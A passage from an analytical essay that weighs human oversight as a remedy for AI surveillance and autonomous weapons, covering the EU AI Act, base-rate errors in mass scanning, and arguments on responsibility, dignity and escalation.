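Carpenter concerned records that the government had forced a phone company to hand over. Many phone apps also collect location data, and data brokers resell it. Federal agencies have bought such data without a warrant, on the theory that the Fourth Amendment does not restrict a purchase from a willing seller.

The Defense Intelligence Agency said in a 2021 memo to the office of Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes. The agency kept the locations of phones in the United States in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from its lawyers and senior officials. Staff had received permission five times in two and a half years. This was real oversight of searches, but the agency had set the procedure itself, and no judge decided whether it should have the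 data.

Buying data also removes a check on the government, because a company can challenge a court order to hand over data, while a broker wants to sell it. Government purchases pose a risk that most others don't, because the government can arrest the people in the records. Defenders of the practice can fairly reply that a ban would restrict only the American government and might not keep the records secret, since private firms and foreign governments may be able to buy them too.

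More than two dozen advocacy groups asked Congress in November to end these purchases, partly because AI makes the data much easier to analyse, as Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports. A bill from Representative Thomas Massie would require probable cause before federal law enforcement accesses Americans' private digital data, but it has been in committee since April, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*.

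### The European Union's rules on face recognition

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates some surveillance technology directly. Article 5 generally bans police from using live face recognition, and other live biometric identification at a distance, in places open to the public. Member states may pass laws that allow it where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
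- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes the act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop and delete the data and results.

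This resembles a warrant, except that the judge considers whether police have good enough reason to look for one person, while the cameras scan the face of everyone who walks past. The act has looser rules for searching recorded footage. Police looking for a particular suspect may request approval up to 48 hours after they start, and do not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime.

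Once the act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, Article 14(5) will bar organisations using remote biometric identification from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In these areas, someone may lose their liberty or their right to enter a country because of a mistaken match.

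The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. An intelligence service could therefore use live face recognition without meeting Article 5's conditions or the two-person rule. The act would apply to police use of the same system for ordinary law enforcement.

Intelligence services must still follow national law and, in EU countries, the European Convention on Human Rights. In Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that states intercepting communications in bulk need independent authorisation at the outset, supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards. With these safeguards, states may collect people's communications without first suspecting them individually.

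### An illustration: scanning 330 million people

In a hypothetical example, a government uses AI to scan the records of 330 million people, 3,300 of whom are planning serious attacks. The system finds 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These accuracy figures are deliberately generous, because planning an attack is much harder to recognise than a face.

| | Real targets | Everyone else |
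|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 3,300 | 329,996,700 |
| Flagged | 3,267 | about 330,000 |
| Not flagged | 33 | about 329,667,000 |

The system flags about 333,000 people, and only about 1% of them are real targets. Innocent people outnumber targets by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. If the system made a hundredth as many false flags, about half the people it flagged would still be innocent.

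If an analyst spends ten minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes about 55,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for 30 people. A large government could staff that for a single scan. If it ran the scan every day and flagged a fresh set of people each time, it would need almost 7,000 analysts working eight hours a day. Ten minutes may be enough to notice that two people share a name, but probably not to decide whether someone is planning an attack. If analysts spent eight hours on each flagged person, a single scan would take nearly 1,500 of them a year to review.

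The result also depends on how accurate the analysts are. If they clear 95% of the innocent people and never clear a real target, about 16,500 innocent people remain under suspicion alongside 3,267 targets, so only one in six is a real target. A second, equally accurate analyst whose mistakes were independent would reduce the number of innocent people to about 800, and about four in five of those left would be real targets. This is the best case for a two-person rule like the EU's, and it adds only about 3,300 hours if the second analyst reviews just the people the first did not clear. But two analysts looking at the same misleading file may make the same mistake. Police have arrested innocent people after false face matches that officers could have checked.

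Requiring a warrant before collection, by contrast, would prevent the scan altogether. Before the scan, the chance that any given person is a target is one in 100,000, so no judge could find probable cause to collect everyone's records. Investigators could collect records only on people they already had reason to suspect, and would miss any of the 3,267 targets they had no reason to suspect. Supporters of scanning would regard this as a serious drawback.

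The government might instead propose to scan everyone and get warrants only for the people it flags. Courts do not define probable cause as a percentage, but a 1% chance that someone is a target would almost certainly be too low to justify a warrant on the flag alone. Two rounds of careful review might produce a strong enough case. But before a judge considered any names, the software would have searched the whole population's records, and analysts would have looked into the lives of about 330,000 innocent people.

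## The case that oversight makes these uses acceptable

Commanders have always delegated decisions to soldiers. They train the soldiers, give them orders and limits, and answer for what they do, but they don't approve each shell that an artillery crew fires or each step of a patrol that is out of radio contact. People who accept autonomous weapons under human oversight think officers can delegate to a machine on similar terms. Defenders of AI surveillance similarly argue that software may search records that no official should browse freely, as long as a court approves the search and auditors check it afterwards.

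### Judgment before launch

American policy on autonomous weapons relies on the judgment people use when they design a weapon, test it, write the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and decide where to send it. It does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often say it does. Horowitz (2025) tried to correct this mistake in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy, Directive 3000.09, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

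These earlier decisions can prevent mistakes that an operator might miss. An operator with two seconds to look at a blurred image may approve an attack on a tractor. Testers with months to study the sensor may discover that it confuses tractors with tanks, and a commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer a model based on "mission command", which NATO and many Western armies say they follow. A leader states an operation's purpose, the outcome sought and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The comparison between machines and human subordinates has limits. A lieutenant told to hold a bridge can understand that a ceasefire has changed the point of the order,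 and can refuse an order to shoot prisoners. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command, because it depends on the context.

The legal case comes from scholars such as Michael Schmitt, an American expert on humanitarian law, who argued in 2013 that the law does not forbid autonomous weapons as such. Even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians might be lawful in an empty desert or far out at sea. If an autonomous weapon would spare more civilians than the alternatives without giving up any military advantage, a commander might even have a duty to use it. Russia and the United States have argued in UN talks that existing law is adequate.

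The United States also sought support for its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. These states say senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, including weapons. They call for well-defined uses, rigorous testing, training against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons.

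Critics ask whether "appropriate" human judgment rules anything out. It excludes some designs, such as a munition that keeps attacking after the time its commander intended, but it doesn't permanently rule out any type of target or place. Defenders reply that the phrase has to cover both a gun that protects a ship from missiles and a drone that hunts tanks, so the amount of judgment must vary. Legislators can also make the phrase more specific. Arms Control Today reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. Those rules would exclude more weapons, though they wouldn't forbid attacks on people.

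### Defences that already fire automatically

Automatic air defence systems date from the Second World War. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) lists at least 89 countries that have them. The American Phalanx gun, which protects ships, tracks an object by radar and checks whether it is approaching, is on a path to the ship, and is moving within a set speed range. A crew member can let the gun fire automatically and abort if something goes wrong.

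Speed is the main reason for automation. Britain's Rapier system took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Tank defences give people even less time. According to SIPRI, a tank defence that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. The crew can switch such a defence off but don't have time to approve or supervise each shot.

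*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that wants limits on autonomous weapons, accepts that air defences have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. An essay in War on the Rocks says that having a human in the loop can make ship defence less effective. Air defences are therefore a counterexample to the claim that a machine must never attack without a person's approval.

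It is much weaker support for attacks on people in cities. A missile's path and speed provide most of the information a Phalanx gun needs. They are little help in judging whether a person is a civilian, is wounded or wants to surrender. Someone running towards a checkpoint, for example, may be attacking it or fleeing a gunman. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* points out that the older defences were also mostly fixed in place, close to their operators and limited to certain types of target. Scharre and Sayler (2016) drew a similar contrast with future weapons that would select targets over a wide area. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that milder human control may be enough for some defensive systems, but consider unrestrained autonomy after launch deeply problematic where civilians are present.

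The closest existing parallel is the robotic sentry gun, which can detect, track and potentially shoot people. SIPRI found only three models, from South Korea and Israel. The maker of one, the Super aEgis II, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically but that every customer had asked for safeguards. These buyers seem to have thought that firing automatically at people needed more human involvement than firing automatically at missiles.

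Terrible mistakes have also happened with air defences under human supervision. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, believed it was a fighter descending to attack. Supporters of autonomy are right to blame the humans, but sceptics are also right that human supervision failed.

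Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air defence systems and concluded that automation had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They argue that decades of use have quietly lowered the standard of acceptable human control. If so, what armed forces have tolerated in air defence may not be a good guide to what they should accept elsewhere. Defenders of these systems can reply that the alternative is often to let a missile hit the ship. That is convincing for missile defence, but armed forces seldom face the same choice when they use a weapon to search a city for fighters.

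### Arkin's argument about restraint

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers commit atrocities for reasons including revenge, fear, hatred of the enemy, poor training and unclear orders, and centuries of law and training have not stopped them.

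A robot does not need to protect itself. If a soldier sees someone in a doorway holding a long object, waiting could be fatal, so the soldier may shoot. A commander can accept losing a robot, so engineers could design it to wait until its sensors show whether the object is a rifle or a broom. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster and to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new facts to what they already believe. He cites the Vincennes as an example.

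Arkin argues that if robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, armed forces might have a moral duty to use them. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's past support for precision-guided munitions in urban areas.

Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, would confine the robots to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. They would fight alongside soldiers in wars between states, not against insurgents, and people could override them. Arkin supported a moratorium until research showed whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. His prototype had been tested only in simulation, and the unsolved problems he listed included recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded.

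Some of the benefit does not require autonomy, because a remote drone pilot also has little reason to fear for their life and can wait before firing. But Arkin notes that Predator and Reaper drone crews have still made grave errors. To improve on these crews, an autonomous weapon would need better perception and judgment, and those are the hardest parts of his claim to prove.

His argument is also hard to reconcile with human oversight. If people are the weakest part of the process, an override lets them interfere with a more reliable machine. One solution is to let the overseer cancel attacks but never order one that the machine has blocked. Either could then stop an attack, but a commander could still send the robot to the wrong place.

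#### Accuracy and responsibility

Better average accuracy does not settle who is responsible for the remaining mistakes. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians in 1,000 attacks and a machine would wrongly kill 10. Saving ten lives is a strong reason to use the machine, but the families of the ten people it kills may still want to know who was to blame.

Arkin says a human, whether a scientist, policymaker, commander or soldier, must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. States in the weapons convention agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). But a government can name a responsible officer without giving that officer enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame.

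Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of these weapons without relying on total lives saved. They argue that the crucial moral question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. A rough comparison is a well-tested drug, which doctors can be right to prescribe even though it may harm a few patients without anyone being to blame. However, patients can usually refuse a drug, while civilians near a battlefield have not agreed to the risk. The defence is most persuasive when the weapon reduces the danger to those civilians, not just to the soldiers who would otherwise fight.

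### Jamming and rivals

A more practical argument comes from the war in Ukraine, where jamming keeps cutting drones' radio links. A country in that position may see little sense in requiring a person to approve every attack. Supporters say a commander can exercise judgment before launch and let the drone finish the mission.

But jamming also stops the operator from calling off the attack, so the conditions that make autonomy useful also remove some of the oversight that is supposed to make it acceptable. The remaining oversight is the commander's choice of target, area and duration, and any limits built into the weapon.

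Armed forces can also deal with jamming without letting the drone select a target, as they already do with semi-autonomous weapons. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for semi-autonomous guidance, but it supports autonomous search only where the operator cannot find the target first and a cable is impractical.

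A broader argument is that a state that insists on human approval may lose to a rival that doesn't, because the rival can attack faster and with more drones. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable AI, without suppliers' guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors.

This argument explains why a government would want autonomous weapons, but it could just as easily justify dropping oversight if a rival did so first. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) gives a possible example. A January 2026 Pentagon memo meant to speed up adoption and achieve "Military AI Dominance" apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment.

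Defenders can answer that armed forces have their own reasons to test and supervise a drone, because one that attacks its own side or starts a fight that nobody ordered is a poor weapon. These reasons are weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) concedes that states find it hard to give up the military value of autonomy, but argues that the strategic and ethical risks make regulation essential. Scharre accepts that a complete ban may be unrealistic. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, published in Foreign Affairs, he calls for practical international rules on the worst dangers.

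### The security case for overseen surveillance

The security case for mass surveillance is that it could find people whom investigators don't yet suspect. An attacker with no criminal record, for example, may leave no trace except a pattern across phone, travel and payment records, which software might find even if a team of analysts could not.

The strongest official support comes from Britain. In 2016 David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had access to secret material and examined about 60 case studies. He found a proven operational case for intercepting communications and acquiring communications data in bulk, and for holding large personal datasets. He also found that other methods, where they existed, were often slower, less effective or more intrusive. The public has to rely heavily on his judgment because much of the evidence is secret.

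American reviewers reached a different conclusion about a different programme, the bulk collection of domestic telephone records. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board did find surveillance under Section 702 valuable. Surveillance of a suspected extremist's email address in Pakistan under that law led the FBI to Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway. But that success came from watching a chosen foreign target rather than the whole American population. These reviews also predate today's AI, so they do not show how much it would add.

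Searches for missing people are easier to defend because police know whom they want to find. In 2018 Delhi police compared photographs of missing children with pictures of about 45,000 children in care homes, and reported almost 3,000 matches in four days. The search covered a limited group and was for the children's own benefit. A court could approve a similar search with a time limit and require police to delete results about anyone else. Running the same software on every street camera would affect far more people, including adults who may have left home to escape someone.

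Defenders also argue that software can protect privacy by sorting records before people see them. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote in 2005 that computer sifting does not invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being," and that it keeps intelligence officers from reading most private data. In the earlier example of a scan of 330 million people, analysts would open files on about 333,000, and no human would read the files of the other 99.9%.

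Whether this protects privacy depends on what the government would otherwise do. If police already hold 1,000 hours of video from the day a child disappeared, software that finds the relevant ten minutes means that no officer has to watch footage of many of the passers-by. But no agency has enough staff to read 330 million files, so without the scan, analysts would have read the records of almost none of the 333,000 people it flagged. Posner's argument therefore works best for searches that people would have carried out anyway.

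Oversight can also be easier when software does the searching, because the software can record every search and the reason for it. Auditors can then look for misuse, such as an officer repeatedly searching for an ex-partner. This works only if designers build in that record-keeping, which is why auditors missed the FBI's unrecorded search filter for so long. A judge also needs enough information to decide whether to refuse a search, including its expected error rate and how many innocent people it will affect.

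### Four conditions for effective oversight

The case for both uses depends on overseers who can prevent harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the role. In practice, such control requires the ability to stay attentive, and suitable intentions include a willingness to refuse.

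| Condition | Overseeing a weapon | Overseeing surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the system | The operator has a working link and enough time, or the commander can set limits that the weapon will obey | A judge can refuse a search, and an analyst can clear a person |
| Understanding | The overseer knows the sensor's weaknesses and who may be in the area | The overseer knows why the software flagged someone and how often it is wrong |
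| Attention | The operator is rested and watches a manageable number of weapons | The analyst has enough time for each file |
| Will to refuse | The operator can abort without fear of punishment | The analyst has no quota of suspects to meet |

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also what make someone morally responsible for an outcome. Having an officer sign an approval therefore does little to address the worry about responsibility if the officer can neither stop the weapon nor understand what it will do. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, supports part of this account. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

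The conditions do not require a person to approve every attack. As with the radar-hunting munition, a commander may be able to meet them before launch if the area is empty, but over a city someone would probably need to keep watching after launch.

It is hard to keep paying attention to a reliable system because its reliability gives people good reason to look elsewhere. Asking them to check everything doesn't easily solve this. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. An analyst with a long queue of flagged people may have the same problem, with much more at stake for those flagged.

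Overseers' willingness to refuse also depends on the institution. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, which could affect a commander who must both win a battle and decide when a weapon is too dangerous to use. Accountability can also backfire. If overseers must file a report when they overrule the machine but not when they agree with it, some will approve decisions they should have stopped.

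## The case against autonomous weapons even with oversight

Some opponents would reject an autonomous weapon even if its overseer understood it, paid attention, and was able and willing to stop it. Others object only to weapons that people control too loosely. Campaigners often make both objections in the same document, so readers can easily mistake them for a single objection.

### Two demands

One demand is to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and those who make it accept oversight as the remedy. The other is to ban every autonomous weapon that targets people, even if a commander or operator oversees it carefully.

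Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* proposes two separate bans. The coalition would ban a weapon if nobody could limit where or for how long it operates, or if it could switch to a new type of target during a mission without a person's approval. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target humans, "even when used with human control".

Even this second ban does not cover a drone that needs its operator's approval for each attack, because such a drone is not autonomous. The coalition rejects weaker forms of oversight, such as a limit on the search area or an operator who can press a stop button.

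Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition and makes both demands. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, the group also asks for a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, including by police.

The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for two similar bans on different grounds. It would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot understand, predict and explain, because using one is close to firing blind. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also makes a mainly legal case against targeting people. A commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and time in which it is active. That is harder with people than with tanks, because a tank will probably still be a military target in an hour, while a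 fighter may have dropped his rifle by then and a farmer may have picked one up.

The ICRC also has ethical objections but leaves them out of that paper. Stop Killer Robots puts ethical objections first. Its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) argues that letting sensors and software determine who lives and who dies is morally unacceptable. If a machine could one day recognise surrender as reliably as a good soldier does, the ICRC's legal argument would be much weaker, but the coalition's moral argument would be unaffected.

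The Vatican has moved towards the second demand, though both of its statements are still versions of the first. An earlier UN statement by the Holy See welcomed a proposed ban on weapons that operate "without human control or supervision". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a letter of authoritative Catholic teaching issued in May 2026, required "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" over lethal force.

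A Vatican position paper in November called for a clear ban on weapons that select humans as targets or that can be expected to cause incidental casualties, according to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Latin American Catholic network's reprint of a Vatican News report. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) also reports the call to ban weapons that target people. The clause on incidental casualties could ban a radar-hunting munition if a family lived near the radar. The Red Cross would also rule out that attack, because it wants any autonomous weapons that aren't banned to be used only where there are no civilians. The rule of proportionality alone would allow the attack if the expected harm to the family was not excessive.

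Campaigners count 130 states in favour of binding rules that prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons, but a state can want such rules without supporting the second demand, a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition complained that the UN negotiators had not addressed weapons that target people at all. Anthropic makes neither demand, since it objects to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's AI is too unreliable.

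### The responsibility gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the argument about responsibility in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft, run by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signaled their surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its software may have calculated that guarding prisoners would tie up too many troops. A court could try a human pilot who did this for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who could be tried when there is no pilot.

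The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people, and they cannot predict everything it will do after learning from experience. The commander ordered the mission, but the order did not determine that the aircraft would bomb prisoners. The machine cannot suffer, so no one can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who can act outside anyone's control but cannot be fully responsible for the result.

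His argument also depends on the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Armed forces owe this accountability to their enemies as well as to civilians. If no one can fairly be blamed for what a weapon does, using it is wrong, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would.

The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for launching the weapon. Even the ICRC, which wants strict new limits, insists that a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for it. A commander who can predict what the weapon will do is responsible for the outcome, and one who launches it without being able to predict this is responsible for risking other people's lives. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that Sparrow wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does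 harm. Commanders can't foresee everything their troops will do either, but they can still be responsible because they are in command.

The law does not fully support this reply. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Prosecutors could charge the commander with launching an unlawful attack, but they would generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and carelessness may not be enough. Human Rights Watch adds that holding programmers liable in civil courts also faces legal obstacles.

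Much of this gap already exists when humans do the killing. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. Its crew chose the building and fired at it. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges because, it said, nobody had meant to hit a hospital. If the lack of a conviction were enough to rule out a weapon, it would have ruled out that gunship. But investigators could trace the attack to named people who misidentified the building and failed to check, whereas Sparrow is worried about cases in which everyone involved acted reasonably.

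A state or organisation might also be responsible, rather than an individual. States can owe compensation for unlawful killings even if no soldier is guilty. Another philosopher, Isaac Taylor, argued in 2021 that the organisations behind the weapons could be responsible when no single person is. This would help victims' families get an apology and money, though some would still want a person put on trial.

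Supervision partly answers the argument. An operator who understands the weapon, sees the target and has time to intervene can fairly be blamed for letting an attack go ahead. It would be unfair to blame an operator who had two seconds' warning and 30 drones to watch, but an inquiry may do so anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

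An institution may even want a nominal overseer. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites the researcher Ben Green's warning that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. According to RIIAL, the Vatican's November paper tries to prevent this by stating that nominal supervision is not control and calling for documented roles, system records and operational logs.

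Better control narrows the gap, as Stop Killer Robots itself argues, so the argument mainly supports the first demand. It gives little additional reason to ban a well-supervised weapon on the grounds that it targets people.

### Dignity

The dignity argument applies even when a weapon makes no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, brought it to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He argued that a human being should make the decision to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost. A weapon that attacks whatever matches a profile treats its victims as objects, because nobody considers whether each particular person has to die and the victims have nobody to plead with.

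Peter Asaro made a related argument in 2012, using courts as a comparison. He argued that due process lets people dispute the facts and also argue that a rule should not apply to their case, and that only a human can understand the second kind of argument. On this view, a state that automated its death sentences would wrong the people it executed even if the software never convicted an innocent person. Asaro concluded that people have a duty not to give machines the authority to kill.

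Soldiers already kill many people in war without anyone considering them individually. An artillery crew fires at a map reference and may never learn who was there. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons do not threaten their victims' dignity more than other weapons do. War also does not offer the hearing that Asaro's comparison suggests, since a soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy combatant.

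Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a person at least chose where and when the shell would land, whereas a machine determines this for an autonomous weapon. But the difference is one of degree. A crew that shells a wood for ten minutes doesn't know who is in it. A munition that searches the same wood for ten minutes leaves only a little more to the machine than shelling does, while one that searches a whole region for a week leaves far more.

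Landmines are a closer parallel, and on balance they support the campaigners' case. The ICRC describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which most states have joined, bans devices that a person sets off by being near them or touching them, but allows similar devices that a soldier triggers by remote command. Campaigners want almost the same rule for drones. However, states banned the mines chiefly because they maimed civilians for decades after wars ended, and a munition that disables itself after two hours would not do that.

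A harder objection to the dignity argument is that an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks also kills their crews, and no one has considered those people individually either. If attacking a soldier on foot this way violates dignity, it is hard to see why attacking a soldier in a tank does not. Stop Killer Robots objects to processing people through sensors, and a tank hunter's sensor detects a tank rather than a person, but that makes no difference to the crew. The Red Cross's legal argument gives a better reason to distinguish people from equipment, because a person's status can change much faster.

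The British roboticist Amanda Sharkey reviewed the dignity arguments in 2019 and warned opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on those arguments alone. Her warning seems right. Dignity arguments express something many people feel strongly, but they prove less than campaigners want if ordinary artillery is acceptable, and would rule out more than campaigners ask for if they also apply to tank crews.

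Limits set before launch do almost nothing to answer this objection, since they don't make anyone consider the people who will die. Having an operator look at each target, with the power to call off the attack, partly answers it if the operator has time to think. Asaro objects to weapons that start an attack without a person's specific and deliberate decision, so human approval of each attack would satisfy him if the person deliberated. It wouldn't fully satisfy campaigners who object to reducing people to data, because software can still pick out people before a human approves them as targets, as Lavender reportedly did.

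### Acting for moral reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two objections to autonomous weapons. The first was that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules, so no programmer could write software that reproduces it. This objection looks weaker than it did, because current AI systems learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and they can produce plausible arguments about moral cases their designers never considered.

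Their second objection would apply however much AI improved. Even a machine that always attacked the right targets would not do so for the right reasons. The three philosophers imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He follows orders, obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. Many people would still think it wrong to send him if another soldier were available. A machine does not hate anyone, but like the racist, it does not kill for the reasons that justify the killing.

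The Vatican makes a similar claim in religious language. Machines "can make only calculations", according to the November paper quoted in Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, while moral judgment takes conscience and recognising others as people. *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (2024) borrows a distinction from Pope Francis: a machine can make a technical choice between options, but only a human can make a decision, which also weighs the values and duties at stake.

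One reply is that the machine doesn't need reasons, because the people who use it have them. A guided missile has no motives, and nobody thinks this makes firing it wrong. The philosopher Michael Robillard argued in 2018 that an autonomous weapon's apparent decisions belong to the people who designed and deployed it, so there is no separate killer whose motives could be missing. This is convincing for a simple weapon that carries out a plan, but less so for one that behaves in ways its designers didn't foresee.

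In 2020, Purves and Jenkins, writing with the American military ethicist Michael Skerker, suggested that soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, and that a commander cannot pass this permission on to a machine that doesn't understand what a life is worth. This would explain how an autonomous weapon could wrong a soldier whom an enemy rifleman could legitimately shoot. But soldiers might not accept those terms. A soldier who hoped to surrender might rather face a machine that reliably recognised a white flag than a frightened teenager with a rifle.

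The 2015 paper also says that much better results could outweigh its objection that autonomous weapons don't act for moral reasons. If these weapons killed far fewer civilians than soldiers did, as Arkin hopes, most people would probably accept their lack of moral reasons.

A commander who launches a weapon to search for fighters has reasons for the mission but not for each death, so this kind of oversight only partly answers the objection. Requiring an operator to approve each attack answers it fully if the operator weighs each decision. An operator who clicks "approve" because the software recommended it adds no moral reason for the attack.

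### Easier wars

Opponents of autonomous weapons fear that leaders would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers, since voters may punish leaders when soldiers die. The encyclical makes this argument in the text published by CCJR (2026), an association of centres for Jewish-Christian relations. It warns that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", contrary to the principle that force should be a last resort.

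Some evidence suggests that leaders think this way. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities", which would have needed congressional approval after 60 days. One reason it gave was that American forces faced no serious threat of casualties. But human pilots and drone operators carried out those attacks, so the problem is not specific to autonomous weapons. Anything that protects a country's own troops, from armour to cruise missiles, may make war easier to start.

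Protecting troops is also good in itself. Strawser, who later co-wrote the argument about moral reasons, argued in 2010 that states have a duty to use remotely piloted drones when doing so spares pilots unnecessary risk without making a just mission less effective. Lower risk could also make states more willing to fight justified wars. Belgium, for example, withdrew its peacekeepers from Rwanda in 1994 after ten of them were murdered, and the genocide continued. Cheap autonomous weapons might also help a smaller country deter an invasion it could not otherwise resist.

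Human supervision does not affect a leader's deliberate choice to start a war, because having an operator watch a screen does not give the government more to lose by fighting. Requiring human approval for each attack would take more staff, but they could still work far from the fighting.

Human supervision is more useful for preventing accidental wars. According to RIIAL, the Vatican paper warns that unforeseen interactions between opposing algorithms could cause rapid escalation. One side's drones might, for example, mistake a patrol boat's turn for an attack and fire, and the other side's drones might fire back before any officer has seen the first report. In a 2020 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A single game is weak evidence about real wars, but the mechanism is plausible. Requiring a person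 to approve the first shot could prevent some of these exchanges, but often not in missile defence, where crews have only seconds to respond.

### Armed groups and repressive police

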